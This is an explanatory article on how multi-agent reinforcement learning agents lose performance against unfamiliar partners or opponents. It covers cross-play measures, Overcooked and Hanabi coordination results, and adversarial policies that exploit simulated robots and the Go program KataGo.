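# When other agents behave differently after training: distribution shift and uncertainty about opponents' intentions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

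## What changes when an agent meets others it did not train with?

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more total reward, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, where they may compete (poker), cooperate (a team of warehouse robots) or do some of both (cars at a junction).

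An agent in such an environment learns from what the others did during training. It may later meet agents that act differently, and a policy that once did well can then do badly even though the rules of the game haven't changed. In their survey *Adaptability in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) observe that algorithms built around fixed training conditions often perform worse or fail outright when deployment brings changes such as unfamiliar partners or unseen objectives.

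The ego agent is the one that the designer trains and controls. An opponent is any other agent in the environment, including teammates. This use of "opponent" follows *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017).

### The stochastic game

The standard model of many agents acting over time is the stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a transition function, and a set of actions and a reward function for each agent. In every round, all agents act at once, and their actions together form the joint action. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action, and each agent receives its own reward. The game is zero-sum if one agent's gain is always the other's loss, and fully cooperative if all agents receive the same reward. Most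 situations outside board games and team tasks fall between the two. A stochastic game with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the model behind ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's own action.

Agents often see only part of the state. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) study a small game with this limitation, where two agents race for food on an 11-by-11 grid. An agent that reaches a piece of food alone earns 1, and two that arrive together earn half each. Each agent sees only the cells within a certain radius and cannot see through walls, so its policy has to use past observations as well as the current one. Petran and Edelkamp argue that not knowing where the opponent is going matters more than not knowing where it is. Full visibility would reveal the opponent's position and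 past moves, but not the policy that produces its next move.

### Opponents as part of the environment

Suppose the opponents' policies stay fixed. Write σ(o | s) for the probability that the opponents take the actions o in state s. The ego agent chooses its own action a and has no control over o, so what it experiences is an average over everything the opponents might do:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σₒ σ(o | s) · T(s′ | s, a, o)

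The left side is the probability, from the ego agent's perspective, of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Averaging the rewards in the same way gives the ego agent's expected reward. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) derives both averages and concludes that an agent facing fixed opponents can treat them as part of the world and learn as if it were alone.

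Their test game, a toy version of soccer on a 6-by-9 grid, illustrates the formula. If both players step onto the same square, neither moves and the one with the ball loses it. Suppose the ego agent has the ball and steps forward, and the opponent moves into that square one time in ten. Stepping forward then loses the ball with probability 0.1. Against an opponent that moves there seven times in ten, the same action loses the ball with probability 0.7. T is the same in both cases, since the player with the ball always loses it in a collision. But P, which the ego agent learned from, has changed.

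This reduction to a single-agent problem is convenient because, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, once the other players are fixed, any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the policy that does best against them. But a policy that fits P also fits σ, because P includes σ, and the training signal does not separate the rules of the game from the habits of the other players. Lanctot and colleagues found that agents which learn independently, each treating the others as part of the environment, overfit to the policies they met in training.

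He and colleagues measured how much a change in the opponent's behavior can lower an agent's score in the soccer game. Their hand-written opponent had an offensive mode and a defensive mode. A neural network that trained only against the defensive mode averaged 0.504 points a game against that mode and −0.272 against the offensive one. A network that trained against the offensive mode averaged 0.897 against it. The grid, moves and scoring were the same in every case.

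Besides changing P, a new opponent can hurt performance by steering play into situations that rarely came up in training, where the network's output is close to a guess. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes this problem for agents that train with one set of partners and then face another, and its remedy is to mix some games with the later partners into the training data. The soccer network probably had a similar problem, because an opponent that stays back to guard its goal gives little practice in stopping an attack.

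### Best responses and equilibria in rock-paper-scissors

Game theory has terms for describing how well a policy does against others, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to illustrate them. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game has only one state, so a new opponent changes only the average rewards.

Suppose the training opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An ego agent that always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average score of +0.25. Always playing paper is the best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against the others' given policy, and a competent learner will find it. If the agent is then deployed against an opponent that plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each, it wins a quarter of the rounds and loses half, for an average of −0.25.

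| Ego agent's policy | Against the rock-heavy opponent | Against the scissors-heavy opponent | Against the worst possible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +0.25 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the equilibrium policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, an agent that plays its part of the equilibrium also earns at least a fixed amount on average, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*). The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper on a widely used software library for learning in games, gives this worst-case guarantee as the reason people often regard equilibrium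 play as optimal in such games. But the table shows that equilibrium play earns nothing from the rock-heavy opponent, while exploiting that opponent's habit earns a quarter of a point a round.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. For an ego policy π in a two-player zero-sum game it is

exploitability(π) = value of the game − what π earns against its worst opponent

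A policy that always plays paper loses every round to one that always plays scissors, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. The equilibrium policy has exploitability 0. Timbers and colleagues average exploitability over both players when they score a pair of policies. Exploitability measures the worst case, so it can mislead if read as a forecast. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one fatal line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. The paper player scored 0.25 a round below the game's value against the scissors-heavy opponent, but would have scored 1 below it against the worst opponent.

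This protection does not carry over to cooperation. Suppose two agents each pick left or right and earn a point if they match. Both picking left is an equilibrium, and so is both picking right. If one agent learned to pick left in training and its new partner learned to pick right, they never score, even though each is playing an equilibrium policy.

Agents are very often trained by self-play, against current or past copies of themselves. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) traces the practice to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that played only against its current self. Later systems choose opponents at random from the agent's current and earlier versions. This broadens the range of opponents, but all of them are still versions of the same agent. If self-play reaches an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum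 game, the agent is guaranteed at least the value of the game on average, whichever opponent it meets later. It has no such guarantee if self-play stops short of equilibrium or the game is of another kind.

### Opponent shift and its four sources

Training rarely involves a single opponent, so the general definition of opponent shift uses probability distributions over opponent policies. One distribution describes the opponents the ego agent meets in training, and another describes those it meets in deployment. Opponent shift is a difference between the two. The ego policy is trained to maximize average return under the first distribution, but its average return in deployment is determined by the second.

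*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem with a family of games that share the same states, actions and observations but differ in their "regime". The ego team does not choose the regime, which can change the transition probabilities, the rewards and the starting position. An opposing team's strategy is one example of a regime. The training and test sets may contain different regimes.

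A shift is not always harmful. If the rock-heavy opponent had been replaced by one that plays rock three quarters of the time and paper and scissors one eighth each, always playing paper would have earned 0.625 instead of 0.25. The harm depends on whether the learned policy relied on the habit that changed.

Shifts come from four sources, which overlap in practice. The one that looks mildest is an opponent that pursues a familiar goal in an unfamiliar way. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up this case in Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards. The ego agent trains against six hand-specified strategies for the second player. For the unseen setting, the experimenters draw six more at random, one from each region of that player's strategy space. The opponent's goal, winning chips, is the same in both settings.

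An unfamiliar opponent may also have a different goal. Petran and Edelkamp test their foraging agent against a forager it has not met before and against a tracker, which pursues the agent itself. It still makes sense to predict which remaining piece of food a new forager is heading for, but such a prediction is not useful against the tracker.

The proportions of opponents can also change even when every opponent is familiar. Suppose nine in ten training opponents were rock-heavy and one in ten scissors-heavy. Always playing paper is then still the best fixed choice, averaging +0.20 a round. If the proportions are reversed, it averages −0.20, while always playing rock would average +0.225. An agent that could tell the two kinds apart would average close to +0.25 in either population. It could do this by treating each kind as a "type" of opponent and updating the probability of each type (a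 posterior) as it observes the opponent's moves.

The last source is an opponent that changes its behaviour during play. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between unfamiliar opponents that follow a fixed policy, those that learn as they play, and those that learn and also reason about the ego agent. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues add that the change can be gradual or abrupt. Their examples include robot soccer teams that switch between preset behaviours and poachers who vary their behaviour to make it harder for patrols to predict. Any opponent that learns will soon notice an agent that always plays paper and switch to scissors, which moves the agent's average payoff from −0.25 towards −1.

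However, an agent's behaviour can change while its policy stays fixed. A team that attacks when behind and defends when ahead may be following one fixed rule that takes the score as an input, and if the state includes the score, the averaged P does not change. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction. Their opponents react to what the ego team does but keep their policies fixed within an episode, and their main setting excludes opponents that learn at the same time.

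### A different problem from unstable training

Opponent shift resembles an older and better-known difficulty in multi-agent learning called non-stationarity. When several agents learn at once, each one's σ keeps changing, and so does the P that each of the others is trying to learn. Papoudakis and colleagues also illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. One agent favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first adapts to the scissors, and the two may never stop adapting to each other.

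That problem arises during training and concerns whether learning converges. Opponent shift can occur even after training has converged. In the worked example, neither the training opponent nor the new opponent ever changed. The ego agent found the exact best response to the training opponent, but still went from winning to losing when it met the new one. The two problems occur together only when a deployed opponent keeps learning.

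Stabilising training while other agents change their behaviour does not prepare an agent for unfamiliar behaviour after training. A common way to stabilise training is to use a centralised critic, a component that sees every agent's observations and actions during training but is not used after deployment. With this information, a change in one agent's behaviour no longer looks like an unexplained change in the environment. Kim and colleagues tested two cooperative algorithms that use centralised information in training, MAPPO and QMIX, on a simulated battle game called SMAX. The teams won nearly every battle against the opposing strategy from training, but their performance collapsed against modified strategies. Teams that trained on several regimes won about 60% of battles in regimes they had seen and roughly 20% in regimes they had not. The opposing teams were not learning during these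 tests, and each team being tested kept the teammates it had trained with, so changes in other agents' behaviour due to ongoing learning are not a good explanation for the drop.

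## How much performance is lost with unfamiliar agents, and how is the loss measured?

Researchers measure the effect of opponent shift by comparing the ego agent's return with the opponents it trained with to its return with unfamiliar opponents. The first return is available from training, while the second depends on the source of the unfamiliar opponents. They may come from another run of the same training program, a different training method, records of human play, or recruited people. For example, one kind of agent for the card game Hanabi averages 24.4 points out of 25 with one type of unfamiliar partner and 4.4 with another.

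### Cross-play between separate training runs

The easiest way to get an unfamiliar agent is to run the training program again with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the network's starting weights. The second run produces agents that never trained with those from the first. Testing agents from separate runs together is called cross-play.

Such agents can fail to coordinate for the same reason as the left-or-right players in the previous section. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-card version of that game, in which two players score a point if they pick the same card without talking. Players from the same training run always match. If runs settle on each card equally often, players from different runs match one time in five.

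With several runs, the results fill a square table called the cross-play matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the average return when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. Pairs that trained together are on the diagonal, and pairs of strangers fill the rest. Call the mean of the diagonal D and the mean of the other entries O. The difference D − O is the usual measure of how far agents depend on conventions from their own run, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*

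A drop of ten points means little without knowing how many points a game offers. Lanctot and colleagues, who call their version of the table a joint-policy correlation matrix, therefore divide the drop by what the familiar pairs earned:

R = (D − O) / D

R is the share of the return lost when an unfamiliar agent replaces the partner. It is 0 if unfamiliar pairs do as well as familiar ones and 1 if their return is 0. In the card game, the return is 1 for familiar pairs (D) and 0.2 for unfamiliar pairs (O), so R is 0.8.

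An agent can have a low R and still perform badly. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third action, they earn 1. Self-play finds one of the two conventions worth 2, but across many runs, agents from different runs average 0 together, so R is 1. Agents that always choose the third action earn 1 with any partner, so their R is 0. They are better partners for unfamiliar agents, but an agent that never did anything useful would also have a small gap, so O has to be reported alongside R.

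The formula also works only if returns are never negative. For the soccer network that fell from 0.504 to −0.272, R would be 154%. Adding one point to the score of every game would lower R to 52% without changing how anyone plays. In a zero-sum game, combined returns are always zero, so a matrix of them shows no loss. For games with more players or with unequal roles, Lanctot and colleagues compute the loss separately for each player. With d runs and n players there are dⁿ possible line-ups, so large games require testing only a sample of them.

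### Laser tag and the need to coordinate

Lanctot and colleagues used the measure on pairs of agents that learn independently. The agents moved around small grid worlds and saw 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. In laser tag, a player that hits its opponent twice with a light beam earns a point and sends the opponent back to a starting square. In gathering, players earn a point for each apple they collect. In pathfinding, each player earns a point once both have reached their destinations. Each entry in the matrix was the two players' combined return, averaged over 100 episodes.

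| Game and map | Trained together (D) | Separate runs (O) | Loss (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

On the smallest laser-tag map, pairs of agents that had trained together averaged 30.44 points, and pairs that had not averaged 10.41 points less, a loss of 34.2%. For the middle map, the paper reports a 62.5% loss, but its own means give 60.7%. The agents in both groups had the same algorithm, map and amount of training, and differed only in their random seed.

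Lanctot and colleagues presume that gathering and pathfinding show almost no loss because the players don't need to coordinate. In gathering, a good route to the apples is good whoever else is on the map. In pathfinding, both players must arrive, but neither needs to know the other's route. In laser tag, a player loses no points when it is hit, so the combined score depends on how often the players find each other, which depends on both players' habits.

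Such habits probably matter more when agents have limited sight. An agent that can't see the other player has to act on an expectation of where that player will be, instead of responding to what it is doing, and training with a single partner produces an expectation that fits only that partner. The loss grew as the maps got larger and the agents saw a smaller part of them. But larger maps also have different walls and longer distances, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase is due to limited sight alone.

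Agents can perform much worse with unfamiliar partners even in a game where every agent sees everything. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested agents in such a game, in which four agents start from the same square and must spread out to four destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the destinations, and each training run can settle on a different one. Agents trained by independent PPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent learns separately, scored 990 with partners from their own run and 77 with unfamiliar partners, a loss of 92%.

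### Overcooked, with models of people and with people

Unlike agents from another training run, people did not learn in the same way as the ego agent. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test how well self-play prepares an agent for human partners. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and serve the soup in a dish, which earns 20 points. Games last 400 steps and take place in five kitchens that pose different problems, including one where the cooks are always in each other's way and another where neither can make and serve a soup alone.

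Carroll and colleagues expected agents to find it harder to cooperate with an imperfect human than to compete against one, and they illustrate this with two small game trees. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the human to choose the best joint plan, worth 8 points, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1.

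For each kitchen, researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people, split the games into two halves, and trained a network on each half to imitate the players. One imitator was available for training agents, while the other, called the human proxy, served only as a test partner. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the first imitator's performance. Agents trained with the first imitator as their partner did much better with the proxy.

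A comparison with people raises a difficulty that separate runs mostly avoid: the new partner may simply be a weaker player. Carroll and colleagues dealt with this by training one more agent directly with the proxy, to estimate the best return anyone could get with it. Call that return G. The drop then splits in two:

D − O = (D − G) + (G − O)

The first part is the loss from having a less skilled partner, which no preparation could recover. The second is the loss from being unprepared for this partner. G was lower than the self-play score, so some of the apparent loss came from the proxy's own mistakes. The self-play agents also scored well below G, so much of the loss came from being unprepared for the proxy.

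Carroll and colleagues then paired the agents with 60 people recruited online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the imitator scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01), but the effect was weaker than in simulation. The researchers suspect that people adapted to the self-play agents' odd habits, which the proxy could not do. They excluded games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

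In one kitchen, for example, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

That was the state of the field in 2019. More recently, Kang and colleagues measured cross-play in the same kitchens, with ten runs per method. The table gives their scores for independent PPO and for their own method, which trains the agent with more varied partners. The losses are calculated from those scores with Lanctot's formula.

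| Kitchen | Independent PPO, own run → strangers | Loss | Kang and colleagues' method | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 → 187 | 26% | 257 → 256 | under 1% |
| Counter Circuit | 158 → 32 | 80% | 246 → 168 | 32% |
| Coordination Ring | 287 → 41 | 86% | 333 → 316 | 5% |
| Forced Coordination | 200 → 10 | 95% | 193 → 160 | 17% |

Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so these losses come from the need to coordinate. The loss is largest in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone. In the remaining kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, most methods do well with unfamiliar partners. Kang and colleagues also tested agents with 40 people, and scores were generally lower than between agents. They attribute this to differences in the participants' experience with the game.

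Good scores in these kitchens may be a poor guide to performance in other kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner the agent has not practiced with. Almost all of those papers test new partners in the kitchen the agent trained in. Zhang and colleagues tested agents with new partners in 100 newly generated kitchens, and the methods that train in a single kitchen failed. Their own agent, trained across many kitchens and partners, did better there and also earned the highest scores with 73 human participants on two of the original layouts.

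Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game, hides some information from the players. In one task, only one cook sees the recipe. On its six main layouts, self-play agents scored 145 to 195 with themselves and −81 to 40 with strangers. Until recently, no method came close to closing that gap on all six. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) largely closed it by having language models write the policy as a computer program. Each run had two hours to write and test a program, without access to the work of other runs. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134 to 231 with copies of themselves and 130 to 218 with programs from its other runs. The largest proportional loss on any layout was 18%.

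Separate runs of one language model have more in common than separate runs of a reinforcement learning algorithm, because every run of the language model starts with the same knowledge. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this may help programs written in separate runs work together. Sharing one model can't be the only reason, though, because programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

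### When strangers from other runs are too easy

Hanabi shows how much the same agents' results can differ between two tests. Players build five coloured piles of cards in the right order and score up to 25 points together. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on a limited number of hints. A hint can convey more than its literal meaning if the players share a convention. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that had learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell the partner that its newest card was playable, a convention that a person would be unlikely to guess.

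In early work on cross-play in Hanabi, agents scored highly with partners from their own training run and badly with partners from other runs, as in laser tag. Independent PPO still scores 24.53 points with partners from the same run and 15.63 with partners from other runs. On the standard test for two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues almost eliminated this loss by giving the algorithm a much larger bonus for random play during training.

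Chirra and colleagues also tested these agents with a pair of bots trained on records of human games and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that hobbyists wrote to follow the H-group conventions. These conventions are a published set of rules that many human players use. The table includes off-belief learning, which restricts how agents may interpret each other's past moves, and a hybrid in which a neural network trains in self-play while imitating a program written by GPT-6 Astra.

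| Agent | Own partner | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| The same with the large bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning (level 4) | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Hybrid, given the H-group conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The large bonus raised the score with other runs by almost nine points but had no clear effect on the score with human-like partners. The runs trained with the bonus had all learned compatible ways of playing, but outsiders did not play that way. Chirra and colleagues conclude that a good score across runs is necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers.

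The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which introduced the bots trained on human games, had already found a similar split. A network that only imitated human players averaged 19.53 when paired with copies of itself. Several agents that went on to train with reinforcement learning scored higher this way, but two of them coordinated poorly with the imitation network. An agent whose training did not push it towards human play did worse with partners whose training had pushed them more strongly towards it.

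The hybrid's last score is impressive because it exceeds the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi gets with a copy of itself. But the hybrid learned from a program whose author had a written description of the bot's conventions. This setup is a reasonable model of people who agree on rules before playing, though it is a much smaller shift than meeting a partner whose conventions are unknown.

The Hanabi results and a test in Yokai, another cooperative card game, suggest that separate runs are a mild test more because they share a method than because they share code. Two companies that build agents from the same published method would write different programs, and small choices in a program can affect what an agent learns. To check whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues trained 22 variants of one method in Yokai, with eight runs each, and kept the 11 variants that played well enough with their own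 partners. Strangers from the same variant averaged 4.89 points and strangers from different variants averaged 4.85, so the differences in code had no measurable effect. The Yokai test covered only one method in one game.

### Held-out opponents and Melting Pot

Alternatively, the experimenter can choose the unfamiliar opponents separately. As in other machine learning, this means dividing the opponents into training and test sets with no overlap and comparing the scores on the two. The SMAX teams in the previous section were tested this way. The method works for both competitive and cooperative games, and the test set can include agents trained by other methods, hand-written programs and imitations of people.

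Melting Pot, a collection of test games from DeepMind, extends the idea to whole groups. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure in *Bidirectional Distillation*. A game without its players is called a substrate, and a population of N agents trains together in it. For the test, the experimenter replaces some of them with agents that the population has never met. The m agents that remain are the focal population, and the newcomers, whose policies stay fixed, are the background population. The substrate and its background population together form a scenario. The score counts only the focal agents:

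focal return = (1/m) × the sum of the expected returns of the m focal agents

Leaving out the newcomers' rewards matters in games that mix cooperation and competition. Feng and colleagues give the example of chicken, a game in which each player either yields (the "dove") or refuses to (the "hawk"). Suppose two doves earn 3 each, and a hawk that meets a dove earns 4 while the dove earns 1. If an unfamiliar hawk replaces one dove in each pair, the average over everyone falls only from 3 to 2.5, while the focal average, which counts only the remaining doves, falls from 3 to 1.

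As in Carroll's kitchens, a focal return can still be low either because the focal agents are badly prepared or because the newcomers are so aggressive that no agent could do well against them. Telling these causes apart requires an estimate of the best possible return in that scenario.

The larger weakness of any held-out set is that someone has to choose it. Chirra and colleagues object that a test population can be diverse and entirely new to the agent without resembling the partners it will meet in use. Their own results show how much the choice can matter. Without being told any conventions, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 19.34 with the bots trained on human games, about the same as off-belief learning's 19.70. With Will-Hanabi they scored 14.87, against 5.19 for off-belief learning. A study with only the first kind of bot would have called the two methods equal. (An opponent can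 also lower the scores for reasons that have nothing to do with conventions, since some training methods produce agents that sabotage games with strangers.)

### What an average leaves out

All of these measures are usually reported as averages, which may not match the score of any actual game. In Forkel's three-action game, agents from separate self-play runs average 0 when paired, but each pair earns either 2 or −2. Someone deploying such an agent would want to know that half the partners lead to the worst possible result.

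*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports a cross-play matrix for 20 agents in a reduced version of Hanabi. Ten of the agents were trained by independent PPO. These ten scored lower on average with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones, and their scores varied more between pairings.

A few bad runs can also distort the average. In one of Wolski's variants, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weak agents, and those three runs are involved in 36 of the 56 off-diagonal entries in the 8-by-8 matrix. The entries aren't independent, because each run appears in many of them, so treating them as 56 separate measurements makes the result look more certain than it is. To estimate the error, Wolski and colleagues use each run in only one pairing.

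Reporting the lowest entry of the matrix next to the mean would help, but that entry is only the worst result among the opponents tested. An opponent trained specifically to beat the agent can reduce the agent's score far more.

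## Why can a very strong agent lose to a weak but unfamiliar opponent?

An agent's average score mostly reflects situations that come up often in its games, so an agent with a high score can still have serious weaknesses in rare situations. Even a weak opponent may be able to exploit these weaknesses. To look for them, researchers freeze the ego agent's policy and train an opponent solely to beat it. They call the frozen agent the victim and its opponent the adversary.

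### Robots that win by lying on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked robots that play simple contests in a physics simulator. The victims had trained by self-play against random older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Because a victim's policy stays fixed during the attack, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a policy that beats it. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, under 3% of the victims' training, and had no access to the victims' network weights.

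In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker trained through self-play won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the runner's observations of its opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start of a game. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the same adversary. It did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%. The adversary's body was just as much in the way when the runner couldn't see it, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw.

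Strange behaviour alone did not have this effect. A robot that moved at random and one that didn't move at all were also unlike anything from training, but each won less than 1% of games as a blocker or in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts. Most of the victims could cope with odd opponents and failed only when an optimiser had selected the odd behaviour for its effect on them.

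The attack worked less well when the adversary had less freedom. In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than normal opponents. It did worse still in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim observing fewer numbers for the opponent's joint positions, 15 instead of 24. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

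Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so retraining may have stopped the sight of a fallen robot from confusing the runner but left it vulnerable to physical obstruction.

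### A Go program that loses to a bad player

The simulated robots were clumsy compared with people, and a more capable agent might not have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, and it combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who will win, with a search that explores possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

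Wang and colleagues' adversary also searched ahead, but used a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and then against versions that searched more. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and ran the attack again. The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

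This adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. The results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single ranking by strength can predict all three.

The attack depends on a cyclic group, which is a ring of connected stones. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the other player captures it by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, as an amateur would, but it doesn't. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the ring.

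### What self-play leaves out

A position enters the training data only if the players reach it. In self-play, both players are copies of the same network and share its misjudgements, so a mistake can survive if neither exploits it. If the network wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, the copy playing against the ring is unlikely to attack it, and without that attack the games provide no evidence that it would have worked.

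David Wu, who created KataGo, says ring-shaped groups probably appear in its training games, but very rarely. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains that the network extrapolates from ordinary groups. One rule of thumb for judging whether an enclosed empty point is secure is to count how many of the four diagonal points around it the opponent holds. This usually works, but it can fail for a group that loops back on itself.

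Average results hide such a gap. Let ε be the share of games that reach the badly learned positions, w the agent's win rate in all other games and v its win rate in these:

average win rate = (1 − ε) · w + ε · v

Suppose the agent wins 90% of ordinary games, loses every game with a ring, and meets a ring once in a thousand games. It wins 89.91% of games overall, so the flaw lowers its win rate by only 0.09 percentage points. Against an opponent that can produce a ring in 95% of games, the same agent wins 4.5%. Further self-play can raise its win rate in ordinary games for years without improving its win rate in games with a ring.

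### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. The table shows how often each adversary won at different search budgets for the defender. The compute column compares the adversary's total training, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the defender's. (By this paper's estimate, the original adversary used 10% of KataGo's compute, less than Wang and colleagues' 14%.)

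| Defender | Adversary | Adversary's compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
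| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary from the rounds | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic | under 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions with rings. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that line of adversaries further, it found rings of a different size and shape that still beat the networks. The developers added examples of the newer attacks to the training in February 2024, but another retrained adversary beat the May 2024 network.

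A separate adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study, Wu says that the rule hardly ever matters and that the same shape is often harmless in normal games. His best guess is that the network learned to ignore the rule in that shape.

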